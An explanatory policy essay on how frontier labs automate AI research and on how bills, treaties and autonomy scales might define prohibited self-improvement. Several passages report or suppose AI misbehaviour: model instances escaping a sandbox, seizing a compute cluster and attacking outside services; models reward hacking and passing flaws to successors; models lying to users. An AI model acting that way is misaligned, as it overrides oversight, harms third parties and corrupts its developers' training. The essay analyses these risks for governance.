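# Autonomy and loop closure as tests for prohibited AI research automation

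## How AI models are built and where AI now does the work

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI models more capable or more efficient, from the first ideas and code to training, evaluation and release. A few years ago people did practically all of it. Today AI models write most of the code at the leading laboratories and run many of the experiments. Several proposals would prohibit AI systems from improving AI beyond some point, and whoever drafts such a rule has to say where that point lies. Banning all AI help would outlaw routine work at every large developer, while banning only research done without any human involvement would not affect anything a laboratory admits to doing now.

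Two candidate tests fall between these extremes. The first depends on who chooses the experiments, and the second on what goes into training the next model. Applying either test requires knowing in detail how a laboratory builds a model.

### From an idea to a working model

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and building a model mostly means finding good values for them. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, take thousands of chips and months of work, so laboratories test ideas on a small scale first.

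A researcher starts with an idea, perhaps a change to the model's internal design or a different mix of training text, and tests it on a model small enough to train in hours. Many ideas fail at this stage, before using much computing power. Every trial needs code, including the training program, the software that spreads the calculation across many chips, and the scripts that record what happened. It also needs data, which researchers prepare by gathering text, images and computer code, removing duplicates and poor material, and, increasingly, having an existing model write new material. AI also does much of the removal. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes language models that act as judges, which laboratories now use on a massive scale to filter training data and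 grade solutions to problems.

Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next fragment, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is still a poor assistant.

Post-training makes the model useful. In some of this training, the model learns to imitate good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from a test that a piece of code must pass, a human rater or another AI model, and its source strongly influences the finished product. A practice task and its scoring together are called an environment,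 and AI also builds many of these. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

Developers then test the model on mathematics and programming, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and check whether the model does what they intended. The results help them decide whether to scale up, which means committing far more computing power to an idea that has worked on a small model. An idea may go through several such rounds, each larger than the last. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of automation among its own researchers, says the goal of this work is to get a new improvement into one of the company's core models, and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop.

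The last step is weight promotion, which means putting newly trained weights into use. Outsiders mostly see this step as a public release, but internal use matters more here because a new model can work as a researcher in the laboratory that made it. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models for AI R&D before releasing them to the public. When OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it said the model had helped to engineer itself, a claim that the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quickly noted. This is possible because a model in development exists in many saved versions, and an early one can work on a later one.

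Real development doesn't follow this sequence neatly. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI explains that it considered sorting research tasks by training stage but decided against it, because tasks such as writing code for experiments occur at every stage and the training process has become much more complicated than pre-training followed by post-training. (O\*NET is a standard catalogue of American occupations and their tasks.) Epoch AI's catalogue instead groups more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. These headings may be more useful than training stages to someone drafting a rule, because they separate choosing what to do from doing it.

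### Four functions that a laboratory can delegate

Handing a piece of research to AI can mean several things. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate four functions:

- Execution is doing the task, such as writing research code, filtering pre-training data or supplying the reward signal.
- Review is checking the quality of that work, and watching the AI that does it for harmful behaviour.
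- Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run.
- Authorization is approving a consequential step, one whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. Examples are a costly pre-training run, the deployment of a model inside or outside the company, and any weakening of oversight over AI systems.

AI has taken over execution more than any other part of the work, though unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 in which AI did well at checking on training runs but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a finished model for its users. Review is following quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's own automation, describes an automated reviewer that reads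 proposed changes to the codebase before they can be merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real gain, but about two thirds would still have got through.

People have kept more of the other two functions. At OpenAI, humans still choose the research goals and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system. High-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of the output of the company's coding tools. Named senior people and committees generally give authorization. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves, and Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose such information voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics.

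The line between execution and direction-setting is also less clear than the list suggests. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version it can write. The new version has to pass every correctness test that the original passed. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Humans set the goal and the measure of success, but Claude chose every rewrite, each of which was a small experiment.

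Pistillo and colleagues would call these operational decisions. In their view, an AI system that speeds up code for AI chips determines only how efficiently models run, whereas an automated researcher could shape how the next model learns and how the laboratory tests it. The distinction seems right, but a drafter would still have to say how minor a choice must be before it no longer counts as choosing an experiment.

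### From autocompletion to agents

AI help with this work has come in four forms, each of which takes a larger piece of the job than the one before.

Code autocompletion is the most modest use of AI in programming. As the programmer types, the tool suggests how the line or the next few lines might continue, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. These tools, the best known of which is GitHub Copilot, reached ordinary programmers in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic's timeline of its own working habits does not include them. Its entry for 2021 to 2023 describes only people writing code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company, so the date when autocompletion became normal inside laboratories is approximate.

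In chat-assisted coding, which Anthropic dates to 2023–2025, the programmer describes a problem to a chatbot, gets back a short piece of code and pastes it into the editor. The programmer still copies every line by hand and so has at least a chance to read it.

An agent is an AI model that takes many actions in a row toward a goal it was given. A coding agent opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, so a person no longer has to carry code and results between the model and the computer. Anthropic dates the coding-agent stage to 2025–2026. It released its own tool, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. That August, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that AI was radically changing the nature of their work. In a later case, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and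 an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same job would take a person two to three days.

The fourth form is the agent that runs a whole experiment, from writing the code to interpreting the outcome. Anthropic's timeline for 2026 describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still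 needed at least one human intervention.

AI began running whole research projects more recently than single experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. The project studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap could be closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings, closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of production size.

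For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who expected near-term automation to concentrate on coding and to progress from better assistance to autonomous agents. They expected generating ideas to be harder to automate. The forecast about coding has come true within about two years. The April project is some evidence that generating ideas is starting to be automated too, at least where someone has already defined what counts as a good result.

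Anthropic's timeline ends with an entry dated "20XX?" and headed "Closing the loop", which describes a time when agents can build and train models themselves. The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Some authors use the term only when no human takes part.

### Autonomy and loop closure

It is tempting to read this history as a single scale, with autocompletion at the bottom and the closed loop at the top. That runs two properties together. The research loop looks like this:

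choose an experiment → build it → run it → read the result → decide what to change in the next model → train that model and put it to work → choose the next experiment

Autonomy is the degree to which AI does a step without humans. It can be low for choosing and high for building, and Epoch AI rates it task by task on a scale from 0 (AI not used) to 5 (autonomous). Loop closure is the degree to which each step leads to the next and the cycle returns to its starting point, including producing a new model, without a human decision at any point.

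AI research can be highly autonomous even when the loop is open. In Anthropic's April project, the agents did nearly everything between the question and the answer, repeating the first few steps many times without help. But a person had set the question, and the agents' findings would go into a new Claude model only if someone decided to put them there.

A system can also close the loop while doing little that resembles research. For example, a laboratory could schedule a job to run every night. The current model answers ten thousand mathematics problems, a checking program keeps the correct answers, and a training script adjusts the model's weights on them. If the new version scores higher on a fixed test, it replaces the old one and produces the next night's answers. The model only solves mathematics problems, and a human designed the procedure, but once it is running, each model produces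 the training data for the next without any human decisions.

Company-wide averages are a poor measure of loop closure. Laboratories have begun to publish them, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an estimate of how much of the company's AI R&D its own AI performs. Pistillo and colleagues point out that, on average, humans may remain marginally involved in most work while AI leads every task in one line of research. That research could then improve models more or less automatically with little effect on the average.

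Each candidate test applies at a different point in the loop. The experiment-choice test prohibits research when humans no longer choose which experiments a laboratory runs. The training-input test prohibits it when a successor (a later model that builds on an earlier one's work or outputs) is trained on AI outputs that no human selected.

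## What a prohibition is meant to prevent and how proposals word it

Whether a drafter should prefer the experiment-choice test or the training-input test depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. People who want to restrict automated AI research usually fear several things at once. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, 20 of whom counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons for concern overlap, but a rule that addresses one well may do nothing about another.

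The harms that matter most for choosing a test are AI progress too fast for society to keep up with, the loss of human understanding and control, and flaws that pass from one model to the next.

### Which test tracks which harm

In most of the interviews, 17 in all, Field and colleagues found a worry they call adaptation lag, in which AI develops faster than institutions can respond or people can understand it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which brought a marked jump in what AI can do in cybersecurity. With automated research, jumps of that size might come every week or even every day, leaving people less time after each one to patch software or prepare countermeasures against an engineered virus. IFP also worries about power, because a company whose internal models are far ahead of publicly available ones might gain a large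 economic advantage, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion.

Neither test measures speed, and any delay it causes is a side effect. Requiring humans to choose the experiments slows research only by the time they take to choose, and a person can choose many experiments in a morning. The training-input test might slow a laboratory more, because people can read very little of what a model writes. A drafter who mainly fears speed should probably limit the rate of progress or the computing power directly.

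Loss of control is a separate problem that can arise at any speed. In July 2026, according to IFP, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox, a closed test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. People were still choosing OpenAI's research goals at the time. IFP expects such incidents to become more likely if models improve much faster than a company's monitoring does.

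The experiment-choice test fits this harm best. Someone who chooses an experiment must have at least some idea of what the laboratory is trying to find out, and can refuse. The protection is modest, because a researcher who picks one item from an AI's list of ten has technically chosen but may understand neither the result nor the model that comes out of it.

A model that helps build its successor can pass on its flaws. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that current models tend to "reward hack", or get a high score by a route the developers did not intend. If such a model grades its successor's practice answers, it might pass solutions that only look right, and the successor would then learn to produce more of them. This could happen without either model intending it. In the worst case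 that IFP considers, a company puts a model inclined to harmful actions in full charge of building stronger models.

The training-input test addresses this harm because it puts a person between the old model's outputs and the new model's training. The experiment-choice test mostly misses it, because a human could choose every experiment in a laboratory while AI-graded data went into the next model unread. Even under the training-input test, human selection won't catch everything, since a slight bias spread over a million grades may be invisible in any sample a person can read. Flaws can also pass to the new model through training code, so the drafter has to decide whether code counts as an output.

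### What "on their own" leaves open

Of the recent American proposals, the one by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, comes closest to prohibiting autonomous self-improvement itself. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes his planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would outlaw models that recursively improve themselves or that alter their basic goals, their containment or their shutdown controls "on their own". The ban would last until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency has approved the activity. Khanna summarized the bill for CNBC in late September 2026, before introducing it. No text seemed to be public by early December, so the phrase "on their own" may be a journalist's and could change. It still deserves close reading because any drafter will be tempted to write something similar.

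It isn't clear how much of the sentence "on their own" covers. If it covers only the changes in objectives and controls, the first part of the ban depends entirely on the meaning of recursive self-improvement, and the companies don't agree on one. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some use the term for any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. The ban would outlaw routine work under the broad definition but nothing that laboratories do today under the narrow one.

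If "on their own" applies to the whole sentence, it could mean that no human started the process, that no human chose the steps, or that no human approved the result. Whether some current work counts depends on which reading is used. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Fortune quotes the company's explanation that Claude can complete most of such a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. A person started and supervises that work, so Claude isn't acting on its own under the first and third readings. But Claude presumably chose many of the steps, so it may be acting on its own under the second.

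The part about shutdown controls is much easier to apply. An inspector can establish whether an agent altered a particular file or switch, and can ask whether anyone told it to. Khanna's plan would also place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory and punish employees who disable logging or safeguards. Those auditors would know what to look for when checking shutdown controls, but they would need the agency to define self-improvement before they could check for it. The plan may intend this, since legislatures often leave technical definitions to a regulator, but the regulator then faces the same drafting problem.

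One option is to replace "on their own" with a requirement of approval. Field and colleagues quote a consensus statement from Beijing under which no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". Approval leaves a record, so this wording is easier to enforce, but it is also easier to get around. By 2025, people debating such limits online had objected that a ban on full autonomy would encourage laboratories to keep a human who merely approves the AI's decisions. At an aggressive company, that person might hardly slow anything down. To meet this objection, the drafter must either find a measure of how autonomous the research is and draw the line somewhere in the middle, or regulate dangerous abilities instead of research methods.

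*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement published on September 28, 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, calls on countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. Brakel doesn't define the term or say how far companies should limit it or who would decide that the research had succeeded. A political statement can leave these questions open. But "limit" implies that companies already practice recursive self-improvement and could do less of it, whereas Khanna's "ban" needs a point at which it begins to apply.

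### Limits on what a system can do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar largely avoid the question of autonomy in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit systems above a certain level of ability, but the sources differ on the level. Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, defines the prohibited systems as those that exceed human cognitive ability. A system exactly as good as people would therefore be prohibited only under the summary's definition. Both versions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

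The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders addresses self-improvement indirectly. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification only as a warning sign. Developers would want to know whether self-modification is itself banned, because some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

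Neither account explains what counts as modifying one's own functions. A training program, not the model itself, normally adjusts the model's weights. But a coding agent can edit the software that supplies its tools and memory, which is ordinary programming and arguably changes how the agent functions. Read literally, the wording might cover that edit but not a laboratory in which one model designs a separate successor from scratch. The deception criterion is even broader. Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to their users, so a strict reading would ban products that many people use every day.

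The big developers' own thresholds also depend on ability or on the rate of progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its highest level for self-improvement at a superhuman research agent, or at a generational improvement in models achieved in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustained for several months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its version of May 2025, set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the next at a dramatic acceleration of progress. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates, and another for AI that could replace any Google team working on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

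A threshold on the rate of progress addresses speed far more directly than either of the two tests, but it doesn't measure human control. A laboratory could cross it with people choosing every experiment, or stay below it with no people at all if progress remained ordinary. Applying the threshold also requires estimating how much of an acceleration came from AI when the company was adding chips and staff in the same months. The company makes that estimate itself and can also rewrite the threshold.

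### Limits on the research itself

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict research whether people or AI systems carry it out. MIRI wants to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, and to stop progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and would approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more. A new training run the size of the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would exceed the treaty's limit but fall below the bill's threshold.

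A cap on training alone would not limit AI capabilities for long, because better algorithms and data yield a more capable model from the same number of operations. MIRI therefore adds a prohibition on dangerous research, which it describes as work that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This definition depends on where the research leads. A researcher who finds a way to train a small model with less compute may not know whether it will also help with a huge one, and an inspector will know even less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the MIRI draft as its framework and catalogues 28 kinds of mechanism for checking compliance, but deliberately leaves open where restricted research begins.

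MIRI's approach has an advantage over a ban on autonomous research, because a laboratory can't evade it by hiring somebody to click "approve". The treaty restricts human research too. The disadvantage is that it prohibits a great deal of work that nobody would call automated.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made a milder proposal. Their letter, Pacing the Frontier, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP objects that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean almost any policy. Under the definition IFP proposes, analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would give it incentives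 to move chips and talent to running existing models for more users, developing new applications, or researching how to make AI and society safer.

Under this scheme a company could still improve its models much faster than companies do today, and the penalty for crossing the line would be much milder than a prison term. Mistakes in drawing the line would therefore do less harm, which is useful when nobody knows where it should go. IFP hasn't decided whether pacing should apply to research above a certain speed or to particular kinds of capability, and leaves that to later analysis. It also leaves open how strong the incentives would have to be. A company that believes it is months from fully automated research might turn down a very large subsidy.

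### Doubts about drawing any line

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw difficulties. A forecasting researcher described the main one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a harmless model might reach it and a dangerous one might not. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it. One participant pointed out that even a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, optimizes programs, so it isn't obvious how little improvement should count.

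This tension affects both candidate tests. Whether a human selected a batch of training data is a fairly concrete question, and for that reason the answer may be little help in judging whether the next model is safe. Whether humans still direct the research is more relevant but harder to establish.

Participants also worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and that one drawn too late would be pointless. One researcher at a frontier company predicted that AI might reach a fixed threshold without it mattering much. Something like this has arguably happened already. A rule written in 2023 might well have prohibited AI from writing most of a laboratory's code. Laboratories passed that point, and in August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarks still showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, although IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks did. Progress may have sped up since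 then. IFP cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for the length of software task that AI can complete, but in November 2026 the evaluator METR put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

The interviews don't show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed came partly through personal networks. They spoke in late summer 2025, before AI had taken over much of the work that a rule would now have to cover. But the argument about concreteness doesn't depend on the sample, and none of the proposals above has answered it.

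There is also a case against prohibiting automated research at all. Faster AI progress could bring economic growth and cures for diseases, and a ban would delay both, including for people who are ill now. The danger is also uncertain. IFP considers it possible that full automation would only sustain the present rate of progress, or that a shortage of data would limit progress. A ban may also stop work on safety. The Anthropic project in which Claude agents chose all the experiments was about supervising stronger models, one of the safety problems people most want solved. A drafter could exempt safety research, but methods for supervising a model can often be used to train a better one.

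Scher and colleagues want a far-reaching halt but acknowledge its drawbacks: lost benefits, some risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This seems to be a strong argument against a purely national ban. The sponsors of both American bills partly accept it, since both bills call for international agreements. The argument is weaker against a rule that many countries adopt together, though such a rule needs inspectors with access to other countries' laboratories. Some of the interviewed researchers thought that enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

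Support for measures less drastic than a ban is broad. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes superintelligence seriously, praised Sanders and Casar for acting but declined to endorse their ban and asked for something "more measured". Almost all the researchers in the interview study favoured transparency, including many who disliked red lines. A reporting duty doesn't stop a laboratory from doing anything, so it can't replace a prohibition for someone who thinks the danger is close. Its drafters also still have to define their terms. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, would let federal evaluators request developers' estimates of the work that AI completes without human review, and a developer can't estimate that until someone has decided what counts as review.

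## Choosing a scale for how autonomous AI research is

A rule that permits some automation and prohibits more needs a way to measure how much automation there is. Engineers have rated the autonomy of machines since the 1970s, and in 2026 several groups published scales specifically for AI research. A drafter could use any of these scales, but they measure different things, and a system at the top of one may be in the middle of another.

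### Levels of automation in human-factors research

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It sets out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the wording that later became standard, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

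The scale is still useful to a drafter because it separates approval from veto, which sound alike but have different results when nobody responds. If an agent proposes a large training run while the staff are asleep, level 5 requires it to wait for approval, while level 6 lets it start unless someone vetoes it. The Beijing statement's phrase "without explicit human approval" corresponds to level 5, but a law that required only "human oversight" might allow level 6 or 7.

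But Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe a single decision, and a system can gather all the information for a decision without making it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore rated four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In AI research, acquiring information means collecting training logs, test scores and published papers, and analysing it means working out why a run went badly. Selecting an action is choosing the next experiment, and carrying it out is writing the code and running it. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. In their view, automation replaces some of people's work and changes the rest, so a researcher who used to plot results and now checks an AI's plots has a different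 job and may be worse at it.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) looked for such effects in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared people working with different degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later function or did more of the same one. More automation improved performance in normal operation and, less clearly, reduced workload. It also reduced situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, and worsened performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

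The boundary between analysis and action selection is close to the experiment-choice test, because reading the last experiment's results is analysis and picking the next experiment is action selection. A drafter who wants people to remain able to notice and handle a failure therefore has some evidence for a rule that lets AI analyse freely but not choose the next experiment.

But the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found comes slightly earlier than the one set by the experiment-choice test. It lies where automation begins to support action selection, which includes recommending an action that a person may refuse. If a researcher picks from an AI's list of ten experiments, the work passes the test, but the AI's help has already crossed the boundary. Taken literally, the finding supports a stricter rule requiring people to think of the experiments themselves. Few laboratories would accept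 that rule, and it would prohibit much help that seems harmless.

It's also uncertain how well the finding transfers to research. An operator in a typical experiment has to react to a failure quickly, whereas a research project that has gone wrong may run for weeks before anyone notices, which gives people more time to recover but also lets the error spread. Eighteen experiments is also not many, and Wickens helped devise the model they were used to assess.

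### The case against levels

Some people who work on automation would rather not use levels at all. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department abandon them. It thought levels focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operators work together. A single scale also suggests that every gain in automation reduces human control, which needn't be true.

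This is a good argument against a law that simply prohibits "AI research above level 6", but a much weaker one against rating each function separately. As a replacement, the board proposed a framework in which designers state which cognitive functions belong to people and which to computers, and in which the division can change from one phase of a mission to the next. Rating four functions separately achieves much of the same thing.

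David Kaber, who had co-written a history of the field with Parasuraman, Wickens and others, *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), later raised a more basic objection, questioning both the evidence for the models and their value to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning largely sided with Kaber. They want researchers to study the problems of real workplaces instead of artificial laboratory tasks, and they agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

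An AI laboratory is certainly a complex system, so their doubt weakens any prediction that researchers will lose their understanding of the work at the point where AI starts choosing experiments. The drafter therefore loses part of the scientific case for drawing the line at that point. The four functions still work as a description, because an inspector can record who selected an experiment without a theory of how selecting affects a person's understanding.

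### Scales made for AI research

Epoch AI rates each task in its catalogue of AI research separately, on this scale:

- 0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- 1, marginal: AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text.
- 2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human does most of the steering and reviews everything.
- 3, collaborates: AI does large pieces under close direction, and a human makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.
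- 4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves.
- 5, autonomous: AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

The scale measures how much of a task AI does, so it can show a loss of human choice only where the task is to make a choice. Epoch AI divided the catalogue more finely around tasks that need some "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training method. Someone applying the experiment-choice test would need the ratings for those tasks and could ignore most of the others.

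Level 4 is the difficult level to write a rule for. A human still approves the output, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that this definition of "leads" doesn't require the human to understand the output. A researcher could approve a plan of experiments without being able to explain it, and the rating would still be 4. A rule that prohibits only level 5 permits this, but a rule that also prohibits level 4 would prohibit cases in which the researcher understood the plan perfectly and simply agreed with it.

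Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and asks for better methods. It also acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what matters. This could happen soon on a small scale. For example, human researchers write memos on their main findings, but AI agents may have other ways of passing findings to each other. A low rating for memo-writing would then mean only that nobody writes memos any more, and readers couldn't use it to judge who is in charge.

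The ZGCM Team, a Chinese group, published a scale that is easier to turn into a rule. It appears in *ZGCM-1* (2026), which is mainly a report on a small open model with about 7.4 billion weights that the team built with a great deal of help from agents. The scale rates the autonomy of those agents. At L1, people run the work and AI helps with individual steps. At L2, AI executes procedures that people have specified. At L3, it adapts routine work but needs approval for consequential decisions. At L4, it plans, executes and repeats work on its own within objectives that people have set. At L5, it also finds the objectives. The team rated 11 kinds of task at levels from L2 to L4, and takes this as a reason not to give a whole laboratory one level.

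The team wrote separate criteria for each kind of task. In the criteria for experiments, people give up control in stages. At L2, AI launches experiments from fixed templates. At L3, it designs routine experiments and adjusts the plan, but refers major failures, budget changes and consequential interpretations to people. At L4, it plans one experiment after another, given a research objective and a limit on resources. It comes up with the research questions only at L5.

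The experiment-choice test, as worded, would therefore prohibit L4 experimentation and arguably some of L3. A drafter who only wants to stop AI from picking its own research questions has to write "questions" instead of "experiments", which moves the line up one level. The change would matter immediately, because the ZGCM Team already rates its own experimentation at L4.

The training-input test falls at a different place on the same rubric. For synthetic data (training material written by a model), people select the output at L1. At L2, the second-lowest level, a model produces data in bulk from fixed prompts and predefined filters select from it, so human selection is gone even though the AI has hardly any freedom. A rule based on the training-input test could prohibit this work and still allow an L4 agent to run experiments for months, provided that none of its outputs went into training.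 No single threshold on this scale, or probably on any autonomy scale, can express both tests.

### Scales that rate self-improvement

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a scale for recursive self-improvement in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes their interest in self-improvement as a way to contain the rising cost of developing models, so the scale is a roadmap and wasn't designed for setting prohibitions. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarizes the levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it decides what the model learns next and how the model adapts after deployment. At Level 5, it can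 redesign the improvement process.

A ban on Level 5 could prohibit a system under fairly tight human control, because the researchers allow people to set objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases even at that level. The researchers also sorted 491 existing papers by level and put 5.9% of them, about 29, at Level 5. A drafter who borrowed the label would therefore prohibit some published research without knowing whether it was dangerous. The count doesn't mean that 29 runaway systems exist, since sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem.

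Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese commentary from July 2026, ties legal requirements to its own five-level scale. Ordinary research assistance would face no extra limits. A system that optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. One that proposes hypotheses and modifies its own structure would face resource limits and mandatory outside tests, and one that does most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. For complete self-improvement, the proposal would in principle prohibit unsupervised development and require international assessment of every experiment.

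Graded duties make rating mistakes less harmful. If an inspector rates a laboratory one level too high, the laboratory might face an unnecessary audit, whereas under a simple ban it would have to stop work. The scheme still needs to define "unsupervised" for its highest level, and a laboratory near that level would have strong reason to dispute the definition.

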